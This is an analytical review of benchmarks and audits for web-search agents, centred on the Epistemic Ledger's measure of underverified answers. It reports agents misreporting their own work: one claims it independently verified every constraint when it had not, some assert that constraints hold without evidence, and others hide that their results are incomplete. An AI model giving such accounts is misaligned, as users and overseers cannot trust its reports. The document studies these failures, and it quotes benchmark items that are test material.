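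The result shows that a total score is weak evidence of how a model reached its answers. Two models with similar amounts of connected reasoning had different scores, and a reader comparing only the scores would have mistaken the difference for progress in multi-hop reasoning. The result doesn't prove that XLNet ignored one of the paragraphs when it had both, because it concerns what a model could do without a fact.

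The same group then wrote new questions for *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022), which contains about 25,000 questions of two to four steps. They are assembled from single-step questions so that each step after the first needs an earlier answer. A single-hop model scored 30 points lower on it than on earlier sets. A stricter version pairs each question with a near-identical one for which the supplied text lacks a necessary fact. A model earns credit only if it answers the first correctly and recognizes that the text doesn't support an answer to the second. A model that skips the step with the missing fact will tend to give the same answer to both and lose the credit, so the final answers can reveal a skipped step.

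For a search agent, removing a passage is a less decisive test, because the model may remember what the passage said. Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, ran 300 HotpotQA questions and 257 single-step questions with and without their supporting passages in a collection of 21 million passages. When the supporting passages were missing, the search tool still returned its closest matches, and two Qwen3 models declined to answer only 23% of the time on average. When the tool returned a sentence refusing the search, they declined 97% of the time. The same message raised the refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 by only two percentage points, because they answered from memory. A correct answer from memory would count as a failure to notice missing evidence in a MuSiQue-style test, but as a success in an ordinary accuracy score.

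### Scoring a list of answers

Asking for every item that fits the question is another way to make a skipped constraint change the answer. In the earlier five-candidate example, $c_1$ is true of A, B, C and D, and $c_2$ is true of A, B and E. If the question asks for every item that satisfies both, the correct list is A and B. An agent that forgets $c_2$ also returns C and D, which shows the omission. In a single-answer question with all four constraints, an agent that happened to find A first and checked only $c_1$ would get full marks.

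*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the open web. It contains 900 prompts in 17 fields, most notably prompts that ask for a complete list. One asks for all countries with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, using World Bank data for 2023. An agent that skips the immunization figures will probably list too many countries. For each prompt, three reviewers researched the answer without seeing the answer key, and the team removed prompts that turned out to be ambiguous.

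If $S$ is the set of items that the agent submits and $G$ is the correct set, the score combines precision $P$, the share of submitted items that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of correct items that the agent found:

$$P = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}, \qquad R = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The agent that returned A, B, C and D has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. This F1 counts items, while HotpotQA's counts words.

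Gupta and colleagues also sort responses into four categories. A response is fully correct if it matches the correct set exactly, "correct with extraneous answers" if it contains every correct item and at least one wrong one, and fully incorrect if it contains no correct item. The rest are partially correct. The table gives four of the ten systems they reported on in January 2026, all of which now have stronger successors. The last column shows the share of responses with every correct item that also included wrong ones.

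| System | Fully correct | Correct with extraneous answers | Partially correct | Fully incorrect | F1 | Share of complete responses with extra items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 81.9 | 13.5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 8.1% | 12.6% | 14.1% | 79.0 | 11.1% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 11.7% | 23.9% | 20.1% | 66.5 | 21.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.8% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 71.0% | 22.2 | 12.9% |

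Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest share of responses that contained all the correct items plus at least one wrong one, at 1.9%, but it seldom found all the correct items. When it did, it added a wrong one about as often as the Gemini agent. Partially correct responses can also contain wrong items, so none of these columns shows how often an agent includes wrong items overall.

Questions that require a list can reveal errors that single-answer questions might not, as one failure by GPT-5 Pro shows. The model had to list the botanists with papers in one section of an Oxford manuscript collection who had never been Sherardian Professor of Botany. It found the right list of botanists but did not properly remove those who had held the post. If the question had described a single botanist with the same two constraints, the model might have named the right person without checking who had held the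 professorship.

An extra item is a candidate that the agent included in its answer even though it fails a constraint. Usually the agent didn't check that constraint, but it may have checked and misread the evidence. It may also have included a doubtful item on purpose, to avoid missing a correct one. Gupta and colleagues call this hedging, and give the example of answering "Canberra or Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital.

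When an item is missing from the list, it is harder to tell whether poor checking was the cause, since the agent may never have found the item. An agent can also skip a requirement without changing the list if that requirement rules out no candidates. For example, if every country with the right population and life expectancy also had a high immunization rate, an agent could ignore immunization and still be fully correct. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that without the agent's trajectory, it is hard to tell sound reasoning from a lucky guess.

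Stricter scoring doesn't solve this. OpenRouter's *WideSearch* page describes a benchmark of 200 tasks in which the agent fills in a table, such as all launches of a rocket family with their dates and outcomes. A task counts only if every row and cell is right. An agent is therefore less likely to succeed by luck, but a table with one misread date and a table full of unchecked entries both score zero.

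List scores also depend on a complete answer key. If an agent finds a valid item that the annotators missed, it counts as an error, just like an item included because the agent skipped a constraint. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* avoids this problem by using artificial constraints based on hash computations, which turn text into seemingly random numbers. A program can test any item against these constraints, so the correct list is known exactly. No search engine can pick out the matching items in advance, so the agent has to go through them all. However, the tasks look much less like anything a person would ask.

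Researchers can also use a fixed collection of documents to measure how much of the relevant material an agent finds. In *MExAS*, Wolfson (2026) asked agents to find every relevant answer in ten collections from fact-checking, programming, law and medicine. The collections range from about 4,700 to about 291,000 entries, according to CogComp's dataset page. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached an F1 of 64.4%, slightly below the 66.7% an agent would score by finding half of the correct answers and no wrong ones.

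Wolfson also found that agents running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent software, rarely told the user that their results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of the collection. An F1 score does not reflect this omission, because it is the same whether or not the agent admits the gap.

### Checks that the question leaves unstated

The questions in BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA state their constraints, but people often leave theirs unstated. For example, someone who asks for a day's itinerary in a city expects the museums on it to be open. Pruthi (2026) points out in *BlindToChange* that benchmarks like BrowseComp cannot expose an agent's failure to question its own assumptions, because the questions state what the agent has to find.

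BlindToChange consists of requests for recommendations where a recent event, such as a temporary closure, rules out an obvious candidate. An agent that doesn't check for the event is likely to recommend that candidate, so here too a skipped check changes the answer. Pruthi also asked the systems about the event directly, to distinguish failing to look from being unable to find the information. They scored up to 27.5 points higher on these direct questions than on the requests that didn't mention the event, even with high reasoning effort.

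The gap shows that the agents could often have found the information, but not whether they failed to search for it or found it and ignored it. To find out, Pruthi had to examine the search trajectories. In more than half of the failures, the agent had not searched directly to see whether the relevant fact had changed.

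## An audit that keeps a ledger of support and belief for each constraint

Ko and colleagues built the Epistemic Ledger, a general method for reading trajectories, whereas Pruthi read them to find out one thing about each failure. A language model reads a finished run turn by turn and fills in a table of candidates and constraints. For each pair, it records whether the retrieved text supports the constraint and whether the agent's written reasoning treats the constraint as satisfied. The finished table shows which constraints the agent left open, and comparing the two entries gives some idea of why.

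### How the evaluator fills in the table

The evaluator is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It first splits the question into constraints, as it did for the rabbi question, and starts with an empty table. For each candidate $k$ and constraint $C_i$, it records support, $E(k, C_i)$, as satisfied, refuted or unknown, and belief as affirmed, denied or unaddressed.

Each candidate also has a status. It is active while the agent is focusing on it or has chosen it as the answer, stored if it has come up and remains possible, and rejected once the agent has ruled it out. In one example, a search turns up three singers, and Drake stays active for the whole run while Justin Bieber and The Weeknd stay stored. Only active candidates count towards the verdict, because the agent doesn't need to check a candidate that it isn't going to give as its answer.

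At each turn, the evaluator receives the table so far, the agent's thought and query, the search results, and the agent's next thought, in which the agent reacts to those results. It then updates support and belief with separate prompts.

The evaluator is meant to update support using only the search results. It adds any new candidates with every constraint set to unknown and unaddressed. It marks a constraint as satisfied if the results prove it or unambiguously imply it, and it must quote the passage that justifies the mark. It changes a mark of satisfied or refuted only if later evidence contradicts that mark.

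The belief update uses only the agent's thoughts. The evaluator marks a constraint as affirmed if the agent assumes it holds and as denied if the agent finds the candidate fails it. Otherwise the constraint stays unaddressed. In this update, the evaluator also sets each candidate's status and adds any candidate the agent has named from memory without seeing it in a search result.

Only the instructions separate the support update from the belief update. The support prompt includes the agent's thoughts from before and after the search, so the evaluator judges the results after seeing how the agent interpreted them. Leaving those thoughts out of the support prompt would have been safer.

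The prompt also defines "refuted" more broadly than the paper's description does. In the paper's description, a constraint is refuted when the results disprove it. The prompt allows the same label when the results state a related but different fact (a "scope mismatch"), or when a search aimed directly at the constraint finds no proof. The last case is hard to apply as written, because the prompt requires a quoted passage for every refutation and a failed search provides none.

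### The rule for an underverified answer

After the last turn, the evaluator applies the definition of an underverified answer to $a_T$, with a condition on the candidate's status:

$$\text{status}(a_T) = \text{active} \quad \text{and} \quad E(a_T, C_i) \neq \text{satisfied} \ \text{ for at least one } C_i.$$

Refuted and unknown constraints have the same effect here, so the broad use of "refuted" doesn't change the verdict.

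The underverified answer rate, or UAR, is the share of all questions on which the agent's final answer is underverified. Tongyi DeepResearch, the most accurate of the trained agents in the study, had a UAR of 52.1%. The rule as written does not count a run that ends without an answer as underverified, so an agent could lower its UAR either by checking more or by giving up more often. This makes the rate hard to interpret without the accuracy score.

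Ko and colleagues word their formal definition differently from this rule, calling an answer underverified if $C_i(a_T) \neq \text{True}$ for some constraint, which they explain as "violated or not established". If "True" meant true in the world, no correct answer could be underverified, since a correct answer satisfies every constraint. The rule used to compute the published rates tests for retrieved support instead. UAR therefore measures how well an agent documents its answers, and an agent with bad sources can document a false answer well.

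### Four patterns of failure

Illusory completion, in the ledger's terms, means that support is unknown or refuted and the agent has not denied the constraint. Ko and colleagues distinguish four patterns. Three of them depend on the final entries for a single constraint of the active candidate:

| | Agent affirms the constraint | Agent leaves it unaddressed | Agent denies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Support unknown** | Bare assertion | Premature exit | No pattern |
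| **Support refuted** | Overlooked refutation | Overlooked refutation | No pattern |

In a bare assertion, the agent writes that the constraint holds although nothing it retrieved supports this. In an overlooked refutation, the agent retrieves text that contradicts its candidate but affirms the constraint anyway or never mentions it. In a premature exit, the agent answers before addressing every constraint.

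The remaining pattern is stagnation. The evaluator counts a run as stagnated if the active candidate's entries are identical in the last three versions of the table and at least one constraint is still unknown. Ko and colleagues chose the number three empirically.

The right-hand column covers an agent that recognizes that its candidate fails a constraint but gives the name anyway. Its answer is underverified, but this isn't illusory completion because the agent doesn't believe the candidate meets the constraint.

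The scheme has no entry for an agent that admits doubt. Suppose an agent writes that it could not confirm the Philadelphia post but that Feldman is still the best match. It has neither assumed that the constraint holds nor found that Feldman fails it, so the natural entry under the prompt's definitions is "unaddressed". The run would then count as a premature exit, as would one in which the agent forgot about Philadelphia, even though a user would want to know which had happened.

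Stagnation has a similar problem. Ko and colleagues describe it as circular or redundant searching, but they test only whether the table stays unchanged. An agent that tried three sensible new queries for a fact that no website records would also leave the table unchanged. To distinguish persistence from circular searching, the evaluator would also have to compare the queries.

A single run can show several patterns, because it has several constraints and because stagnation can accompany a bare assertion or a premature exit on the same constraint. For a ReAct agent running on gpt-oss-120b, Ko and colleagues report stagnation at 56% and premature exit at 60%, so at least 16% had both. They also count each question under only one pattern, and premature exit then accounts for 82 of the same agent's 215 questions, or 38%. Percentages from the two counts are not comparable, and the shares in the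 first count overlap, so they do not add up to the UAR.

### The failed run on the rabbi question

The run that ended with Stephen Fuchs shows how the ledger works, including some of its mistakes. In its first turn, the agent sent five queries about the past rabbis of the two congregations. The results named several of Keneseth Israel's rabbis, such as Joseph Krauskopf, and listed Fuchs as Beth Israel's senior rabbi from 1997 to 2011.

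The agent then searched for Fuchs's name together with "Keneseth Israel". One snippet mentioned a work that Keneseth Israel had commissioned and a sermon by Fuchs. Another listed him with a congregation in Sanibel, Florida, near the name of another rabbi, who was from Keneseth Israel. A third reported a wedding he had officiated. All three contained both names, but none stated that Fuchs had worked at Keneseth Israel.

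The agent added "Philadelphia" to the query and got the same three snippets. It tried a shorter version of the query after that. Nowhere in the part of the run that Ko and colleagues print does it go back to look for a different rabbi. This was the evaluator's final record for Fuchs, whose status was active:

| Constraint | Support | Evidence the evaluator quoted | Agent's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
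| C1: is a rabbi | Satisfied | His title | Affirmed |
| C2: worked for Keneseth Israel | Satisfied | The wedding | Affirmed |
| C3: worked for Beth Israel | Satisfied | Senior rabbi there until 2011 | Affirmed |
| C4: had held both positions by August 3, 2024 | Refuted | Took a position in Vero Beach, Florida, in summer 2024 | Unaddressed |

One constraint lacks support, so the rule flags the answer as underverified. That result is right, but the entries for C2 and C4 are wrong.

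On C2, the evaluator, like the agent, wrongly accepted a wedding as proof of employment. Published accounts of Fuchs's career mention no post at Keneseth Israel. Hamilton College's *Rabbi Stephen Lewis Fuchs '68* lists congregations in Columbia, Maryland, in Nashville and in West Hartford. An obituary, Hartford International University's *HIU Mourns the Loss of Rabbi Stephen Fuchs* (2026), adds his later years in Sanibel. Neither page is presented as a complete record, but it would be odd for both to leave out a post in Philadelphia.

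The entry for C4 is mistaken, because taking a job in Florida in 2024 does not contradict having held two other jobs before then. If C2 and C3 were true of Fuchs, C4 would almost certainly be true too. The verdict depends entirely on this entry. If the question had left out the phrase about August 2024, it would have had three constraints, the evaluator would have marked all three as satisfied, and the wrong answer would have counted as verified.

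The diagnosis is even less reliable than the verdict. The only pattern the table shows for this run is an overlooked refutation of the date. If the evaluator had judged C2 correctly, the pattern would depend on what "refuted" means. Under the prompt's rule on scope mismatch, C2 would be refuted because a wedding is a related but different fact, and the agent would have overlooked that refutation. Under the paper's narrower description, C2 would be unknown and the agent's claim would be a bare assertion. The repeated searches look like a clear case of stagnation, but they don't count as stagnation here because the table lists no constraint as unknown.

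Ko and colleagues chose this run to illustrate an agent's error, so it doesn't show how often the evaluator goes wrong. But it is a reason to check the individual entries as well as the verdicts.

### Where the 215 questions came from

Ko and colleagues took their questions from five existing benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it was built to test | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Finding answers that are hard to locate on the web | 99 |
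| DeepSearchQA | Compiling complete lists of answers | 43 |
| FRAMES | Multi-hop question answering | 33 |
| LiveDRBench | Deep research on scientific topics and public events | 28 |
| WebWalkerQA | Long searches through websites | 12 |

LiveDRBench comes from *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025). It has only 100 tasks, so the set includes more than a quarter of them.

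To choose the questions, Ko and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to turn each candidate into a graph. The nodes are the entities in the question, and an arrow joins two entities when an agent has to identify one before it can identify the other. Each entity has its own list of constraints. They kept a question only if its graph had a single entity that depended on nothing else and had at least three constraints.

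In one example from the prompt, the agent must find a monument that was erected in the 19th century, restored in the 21st, stands 30 to 60 metres from a train station, and meets eight further constraints. An agent could check these in any order, so a question like this qualifies. In another example, the agent must work out where a building would rank among the tallest in New York City if its height equalled the library classification number of a book that Charlotte Brontë published in 1847. The agent has to find the book first, then the height, then the rank. Ko and colleagues excluded such chains, so their results apply only to parallel constraints.

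The line between the two depends on the model's judgement. The model is prompted to fold simple lookups into constraints but to preserve chains in which every step requires its own identification, so a short chain can end up inside what looks like a single constraint. The count of three can also be too high, since the rabbi question has only two substantive constraints.

GPT-5 grades the answers in this audit and is instructed to accept a response that matches any one of a question's correct answers. An agent can therefore get full credit for finding one item, even though Gupta and colleagues single out knowing when to stop searching as perhaps the most critical skill that DeepSearchQA requires. This makes the accuracy scores for questions with several correct answers more lenient than DeepSearchQA's own, but it doesn't affect the UAR.

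### How well the evaluator has been tested

Ko and colleagues compared the ledger's verdicts with human judgements on 30 questions, half marked in the ledger as verified and half as underverified. Eight crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk took part, and three judged each question. The workers saw the question, the agent's search results and its answer, and decided whether the results showed that the answer satisfied every constraint.

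The majority of the three annotators agreed with the ledger on all 30 questions, as did 84 of the 90 individual judgements (93%). Since the majority never went against the ledger, the other six judgements must belong to six different questions. So on a fifth of the questions, one annotator disagreed about whether the evidence was sufficient. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among annotators beyond chance, was 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

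These are good results for a small sample. With 30 agreements out of 30, the true error rate on similar questions could still be as high as about 10%. For each verdict alone, with 15 agreements out of 15, it could be as high as about 18%.

The bigger limitation is that people checked only short runs. To keep the work manageable, Ko and colleagues used runs with fewer than six tool calls, while the main study allowed up to 100 turns and its three strongest unmodified agents averaged between 41 and 48. The evaluator updates the table almost ninety times on a 44-turn run, compared with at most about ten times on the runs that people checked. Errors can also persist, because a constraint wrongly marked as satisfied stays that way until contrary evidence appears. A longer run gives the evaluator more chances to make such an error, but also more chances to miss a sentence that supports a constraint.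 The short runs don't show which of these matters more, so the direction of any bias in the UAR on long runs is unknown.

The annotators also judged only the overall verdict, not the entries for individual constraints, the agent's beliefs or the four patterns. The ledger for Fuchs would have passed their test, because an annotator who saw that the wedding proves nothing would have agreed with its verdict that the answer was underverified. The rates for the separate patterns are therefore much less well supported than the UAR.

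A larger check is feasible. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) audits search agents step by step, using 190 trajectories in which experts labelled more than 1,800 steps. This shows that people can label the steps inside a run as well as its outcome. But the trajectories average only about ten steps each, so they wouldn't show how well an evaluator handles forty turns.

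Ko and colleagues reviewed the 37 verified but incorrect answers and attributed 24 to problems with the answer key and only two to the evaluator. They cite this as another sign that the ledger is robust.

The order of the steps in that review weakens the conclusion. A ChatGPT model with web search first decided whether the agent's answer or the reference answer was right. If it chose the agent's answer and found evidence for each constraint, the case counted as a gap in the answer key. The reviewers checked whether the passages in the ledger appeared in the agent's search results only when ChatGPT chose the reference answer. They therefore looked for evaluator errors in only 13 of the 37 cases, and found two. In the other 24, the agent's answer may well be correct, but the agent may not have retrieved the evidence that ChatGPT found.

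The check also tested only whether a quoted passage appeared in the results, as the wedding snippet did. A passage that appeared there but proved nothing would pass. All 37 answers came from one agent, which received running updates of a similar ledger as it worked, so they may not be typical of the other agents' answers.

Another concern is that the evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, is also the model on which Ko and colleagues ran two agent designs, ReAct and Search-o1. A model that misreads a snippet while searching is likely to misread it again while auditing. The ledger would then record support where there is none, making the UAR too low for these agents. Having a model from a different developer evaluate the same trajectories would be an inexpensive way to check for this.

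### What the rule counts against an agent

The rule treats all constraints alike, and an answer is underverified whether the agent confirms ten of the monument's eleven features or none. Questions with many constraints are therefore more likely to produce underverified answers, even if the agent is equally careful with each one. If an agent found support for any given constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would fully verify 86% of answers to questions with three constraints, but only 57% with eleven. The same arithmetic applies if the agent is perfect and the evaluator overlooks 5% of the support.

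Some constraints are trivial. The instructions for splitting questions include an example about an Olympic athlete who won gold medals at three or more Summer Games and competed for the United States. The example lists being an Olympic athlete as a separate constraint, although anyone with those medals must be one. The evaluator may accept what clearly follows from the results, and in the rabbi run it accepted the title "Rabbi" as proof of C1. But if it fails to make such an inference, a careful answer is wrongly counted as underverified.

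The audit gives no credit for facts that the model already knows unless it also retrieves them. This is harsh on an agent that doesn't look up whether Philadelphia is in Pennsylvania, but it is reasonable because, as Sang and colleagues point out, recalled facts may be outdated or invented, and in a trajectory a correct recollection looks the same as a false one. A high UAR can therefore come from an agent that knows a great deal and documents little, or from one that guesses. Whether the answers are correct helps to tell the two apart, but only roughly.

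The rule also counts an answer as underverified when the agent has evidence for only some of the constraints but those are logically enough to identify the answer, which Deng and colleagues call an identifying subset. Ko and colleagues don't estimate how many of the answers they flag are of this kind.

Finally, the verdict depends on how much text the tools return. Three of the agent designs, Search-R1, HybridDeepSearcher and Search-o1, could search but not open pages. If a search result cut off the sentence that would have confirmed a constraint, they could see it only if another query returned it. This limit must account for part of their UAR. Tongyi DeepResearch and WebExplorer could open pages, but a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, summarized the contents for them and could leave out the fact needed to confirm a constraint.

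Truncated text can also make an answer look better supported than it is. Ko and colleagues trace the two evaluator errors in their review to snippets with the right keywords but not the context between them, and they suspect that similar snippets lead agents to make bare assertions. When such a snippet misleads both the agent and the evaluator, as happened with the wedding, the ledger records the constraint as verified.

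## How often agents leave constraints unchecked

All ten unmodified agents in the audit by Ko and colleagues gave underverified answers to more than half of the questions. The most accurate agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, did so on 52% of them and the least accurate, ASearcher, on 95%.

Six of the agents use models that had extra training for search. The other four use gpt-oss, a general OpenAI model with 20 or 120 billion parameters, with instructions to search. Of these four, only the two ReAct agents could open pages.

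| Agent | Model | Accuracy | UAR | Share of correct answers that were underverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | trained, 7 billion parameters | 7.0% | 94.9% | about 70% |
| Search-R1 | trained, 7 billion | 13.0% | 93.5% | 64% |
| HybridDeepSearcher | trained | 16.3% | 86.5% | 43% |
| DR-Tulu | trained, 8 billion | 17.2% | 90.2% | 59% |
| WebExplorer | trained, 8 billion | 36.3% | 72.6% | 42% |
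| Tongyi DeepResearch | trained, 30 billion | 56.7% | 52.1% | 34% |
| Search-o1 | gpt-oss-20b | 24.2% | 76.3% | 45% |
| Search-o1 | gpt-oss-120b | 34.4% | 65.6% | 39% |
| ReAct | gpt-oss-20b | 36.3% | 62.8% | 22% |
| ReAct | gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% | 76.3% | 56% |

The last column follows from a chart in the paper that gives rounded percentages, so its figures could be off by a few points.

### Correct answers without full support

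Ko and colleagues report that correct but underverified answers reach 19.1% for Tongyi, without saying what this is a percentage of. In their chart, the four groups of answers add up to about 100% for each agent, so it is a share of all questions. The other three groups follow by subtraction from the accuracy and the UAR:

| Tongyi DeepResearch | Verified | Underverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
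| **Correct** | 37.6% (81 questions) | 19.1% (41) | 56.7% (122) |
| **Incorrect** | 10.3% (22) | 33.0% (71) | 43.3% (93) |
| **Total** | 47.9% (103) | 52.1% (112) | 100% (215) |

About a third of Tongyi's correct answers, 41 of 122, therefore lacked support for at least one constraint.

In the table, Tongyi was right more often on questions in the verified column (79%) than on those in the underverified column (37%). The 79% is probably too low, because Ko and colleagues reviewed another agent's verified but incorrect answers and traced most of them to faults in the answer key. The chart also has no separate group for runs that ended without an answer. The rule doesn't count such runs as underverified, so if there were any, they are probably among the 22 in the lower left cell.

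An agent can also answer correctly but give a false account of how it checked the answer. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a run in which the agent gave the correct title of an essay and said it had independently verified every constraint. Annotators marked that statement as unsupported. Many of the model judges that reviewed the run found no error, apparently because the final answer was correct.

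### Whether more accurate agents check more

Ko and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy generally goes with a lower UAR, and the table mostly supports this. The relationship is partly arithmetic, because a wrong answer usually fails a constraint and is therefore usually underverified. This was true of 76% of Tongyi's wrong answers and 98% of Search-R1's. An agent that gets more answers right will therefore tend to have a lower UAR even if it checks no more carefully.

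To see how large this effect could be, suppose that 90% of every agent's wrong answers and 45% of its correct ones were underverified. An agent with Search-R1's accuracy would then have a UAR of 84%, and one with Tongyi's accuracy would have a UAR of 64%. The difference in accuracy alone would therefore lower the UAR by 20 points, compared with the actual fall of 41 points between the two agents.

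Looking only at correct answers removes most of this effect. Among the trained agents, the underverified share of correct answers falls from about 70% for ASearcher to 34% for Tongyi, so the more accurate agents seem to support their answers better. The comparison is still imperfect because each agent answered a different set of questions correctly.

The ReAct agents don't fit this trend. The larger model answered 39.1% of the questions correctly and the smaller one 36.3%, a difference of six questions. But the larger model's UAR was 13.5 points higher, about three times the standard error of the difference. The ledger's evaluator also runs on the larger model, which should, if anything, lower that agent's measured UAR.

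The increase came entirely from correct but underverified answers, which rose from 8% of all questions for the smaller model to 22% for the larger. Wrong and underverified answers stayed almost level, at 55% and 54%, while correct and verified answers fell from 28% to 17%. This pattern would be expected if the larger model recognized more answers from memory and then looked up less of the evidence, but the ledger is not enough to confirm that explanation. Ko and colleagues similarly suggest that larger models are better at identifying plausible answers but no more reliable at checking them.

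The larger ReAct agent is at least as good as the smaller one at finding the right name, but clearly worse at providing evidence for each constraint.

With Search-o1, the larger model did better on both measures, with accuracy about ten points higher and UAR about eleven points lower. The two pairs of agents had opposite results, so they don't show how model size affects checking in general.

Agents with the same accuracy can also have different UARs. WebExplorer and the smaller ReAct agent each answered 78 questions correctly, but WebExplorer's UAR was ten points higher. Allowing an agent more turns isn't enough to ensure that it checks every constraint. ASearcher's training raised its limit from ten turns to a hundred, but it still had the lowest accuracy and the highest UAR.

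### How the failures change with training and size

Ko and colleagues compare the four failure patterns across three trained agents in order of accuracy: Search-R1, WebExplorer and Tongyi. Bare assertions and premature exits become less common from Search-R1 to Tongyi, overlooked refutations become more common, and stagnation persists. Ko and colleagues attribute the shift to more intensive training.

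Tongyi's model also has about four times as many parameters as the other two agents' models, and Search-R1 cannot open pages. Page access matters because an agent can only overlook a refutation it has retrieved, so an agent that reads very little will rarely do this, however careless it is. The rise in overlooked refutations may therefore partly reflect how much the better agents read.

Tongyi also made fewer premature exits than the smaller ReAct agent (33% against 55%) but more bare assertions (20% against 7%). Ko and colleagues think longer searches lead trained agents to address more constraints without always finding evidence. This is plausible, but Tongyi's runs were only slightly longer, averaging 48 turns to ReAct's 41. A bare assertion may be worse than a premature exit for someone reading the log, because the agent has written that the constraint holds.

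With the larger model, Search-o1 made fewer premature exits (47%, down from 61%) but more bare assertions (27%, up from 20%). ReAct got worse on all four patterns. Its premature exits rose from 55% to 60% and its stagnation from 34% to 56%, though its runs were only about two turns longer. The larger model focused on more distinct candidates per turn than the smaller one (0.24 versus 0.19).

These percentages are less certain than the UAR, because people checked only the ledger's overall verdicts. There is also some evidence of premature exits in small trained agents. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* tested search agents built on Qwen2.5-7B, the model behind Search-R1. According to *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write documentation, the agents in that study trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.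 This figure is not directly comparable to the UAR, because having enough evidence to answer is a looser standard than having support for every constraint.

### How precise the rates are

With 215 questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The 95% range for Tongyi's UAR is therefore about 45% to 59%, which doesn't firmly establish that the true rate on similar questions is above half. The share of its correct answers that were underverified was 34%, with a range of about 25% to 42%. Chance could explain why the smaller ReAct agent's share was lower, at 22%, but the gap between the two ReAct agents, 22% and 56%, is far too large to be explained by chance.

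These ranges reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The accuracy and UAR figures for these ten agents all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 215, which is consistent with each agent attempting each question once. Another run of the same agent could give different answers, and the evaluator's errors on long runs add uncertainty of unknown size.

The set-up can also change an agent's behaviour a great deal. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Tongyi on a different mix of questions, using software adapted from Tongyi's own. Tongyi averaged 7.4 tool calls in the failed runs that they kept, compared with 48 turns across all runs in the ledger study. Counting only failures seems unlikely to explain such a large difference on its own. A UAR from one set-up may therefore not hold in another.

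All ten agents also ran on open models from 2025, and several current systems score above 90% on BrowseComp. The results show that underverified answers were common among open agents of that generation. They are weak evidence of the rate for today's leading systems, especially since the two ReAct agents had very different rates despite similar accuracy.

### Measurements on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a UAR for a frontier model released in 2026, or any other measure of how often all the evidence such a model retrieved, taken together, supports each constraint. Sang and colleagues measure how constraints contribute to answers, but the newest frontier model they test is GPT-5, from 2025.

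The nearest substitute is *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026), which ran 16 models on 100 web-search tasks with the same tools and instructions. Many tasks require several items. For each item in an answer, a model judge opened the pages the agent had cited and marked the item correct only if those pages supported every mandatory constraint. The judge had no answer key and did no searching. It agreed with a human reviewer on 94.5% of 946 items.

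| Model | Returned items with full support | Items whose cited pages the judge could not open | Searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 68.3% | 5.3% | 9.5 |
| GPT-6-Luna-Pro | 67.4% | 6.1% | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 3.6% | 11.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 51.8% | 7.1% | 22.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 38.8% | 11.0% | 16.6 |

GPT-6.1-Sol did best of the 16 models, but its cited pages still did not support about a quarter of the items it returned, not counting items whose pages the judge could not open. It also searched the least. The newer OpenAI models did better than GPT-5.4, which suggests that support for constraints is improving.

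This measure can be stricter than the UAR, because an agent gets no credit for evidence that it retrieved but did not cite. It can also be more lenient, because the judge may find a supporting sentence on the cited page that the agent never received. Without an answer key, the measure cannot distinguish a wrong item from a right one that the agent failed to support, so it does not show how many of GPT-6.1-Sol's correct answers were underverified.

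Liu and colleagues also had model judges flag individual steps in the runs. Constraint violations were the most common type, at 2,124 of 6,503 classified flags. A step could be flagged simply because the agent inspected a candidate that failed a constraint, which is a normal part of searching, so the total is not a count of the agents' mistakes. A separate audit looked for steps where the agent wrongly committed to something and found none among the steps it reviewed, where the judges had raised 349 flags.

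*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which Ko co-wrote, tested newer models on 300 Korean questions, 140 of them with parallel constraints. It scores final answers and does not apply the ledger. With a limit of ten searches, GPT-5.5 answered 45.7% correctly, GLM-5.1 30.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 30.0%.

The researchers also read the models' trajectories and found that many errors came after the model had retrieved relevant evidence. In one pattern, which they call candidate capture, the model settles on a plausible candidate before checking the earlier constraints, then searches only for material about that candidate and treats the unchecked constraints as satisfied. In another common pattern, the model searches for each constraint but never checks any one candidate against all of them. For example, one question described a K-pop group by its members' nationalities, its history in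 competitions and its album releases. The model looked up these clues separately, matched them to different artists and answered "Winner", a group that didn't meet the album constraint. The correct answer was Ladies' Code. Lee and colleagues list constraint tracking among the dominant failures, but they don't report how often it failed on the 300 questions.

Their comparison with people gives a rough lower limit on how often a newer model, GPT-5.5, gives underverified answers. On a sample of 60 questions, it gave 26 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, and declined to answer the other ten. As with the BrowseComp scores, the lower limit is the share of wrong answers, so at least 40% of the questions ended in an underverified answer if the answer key and the sources are right. The figure would probably be lower on ordinary questions, because half of the sample came from a set that the researchers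 had filtered to keep only questions that two other models failed. Four Korean speakers, who had 30 minutes per question, answered nine of the same 60 correctly and seven incorrectly, and ran out of time on the other 44 without answering.

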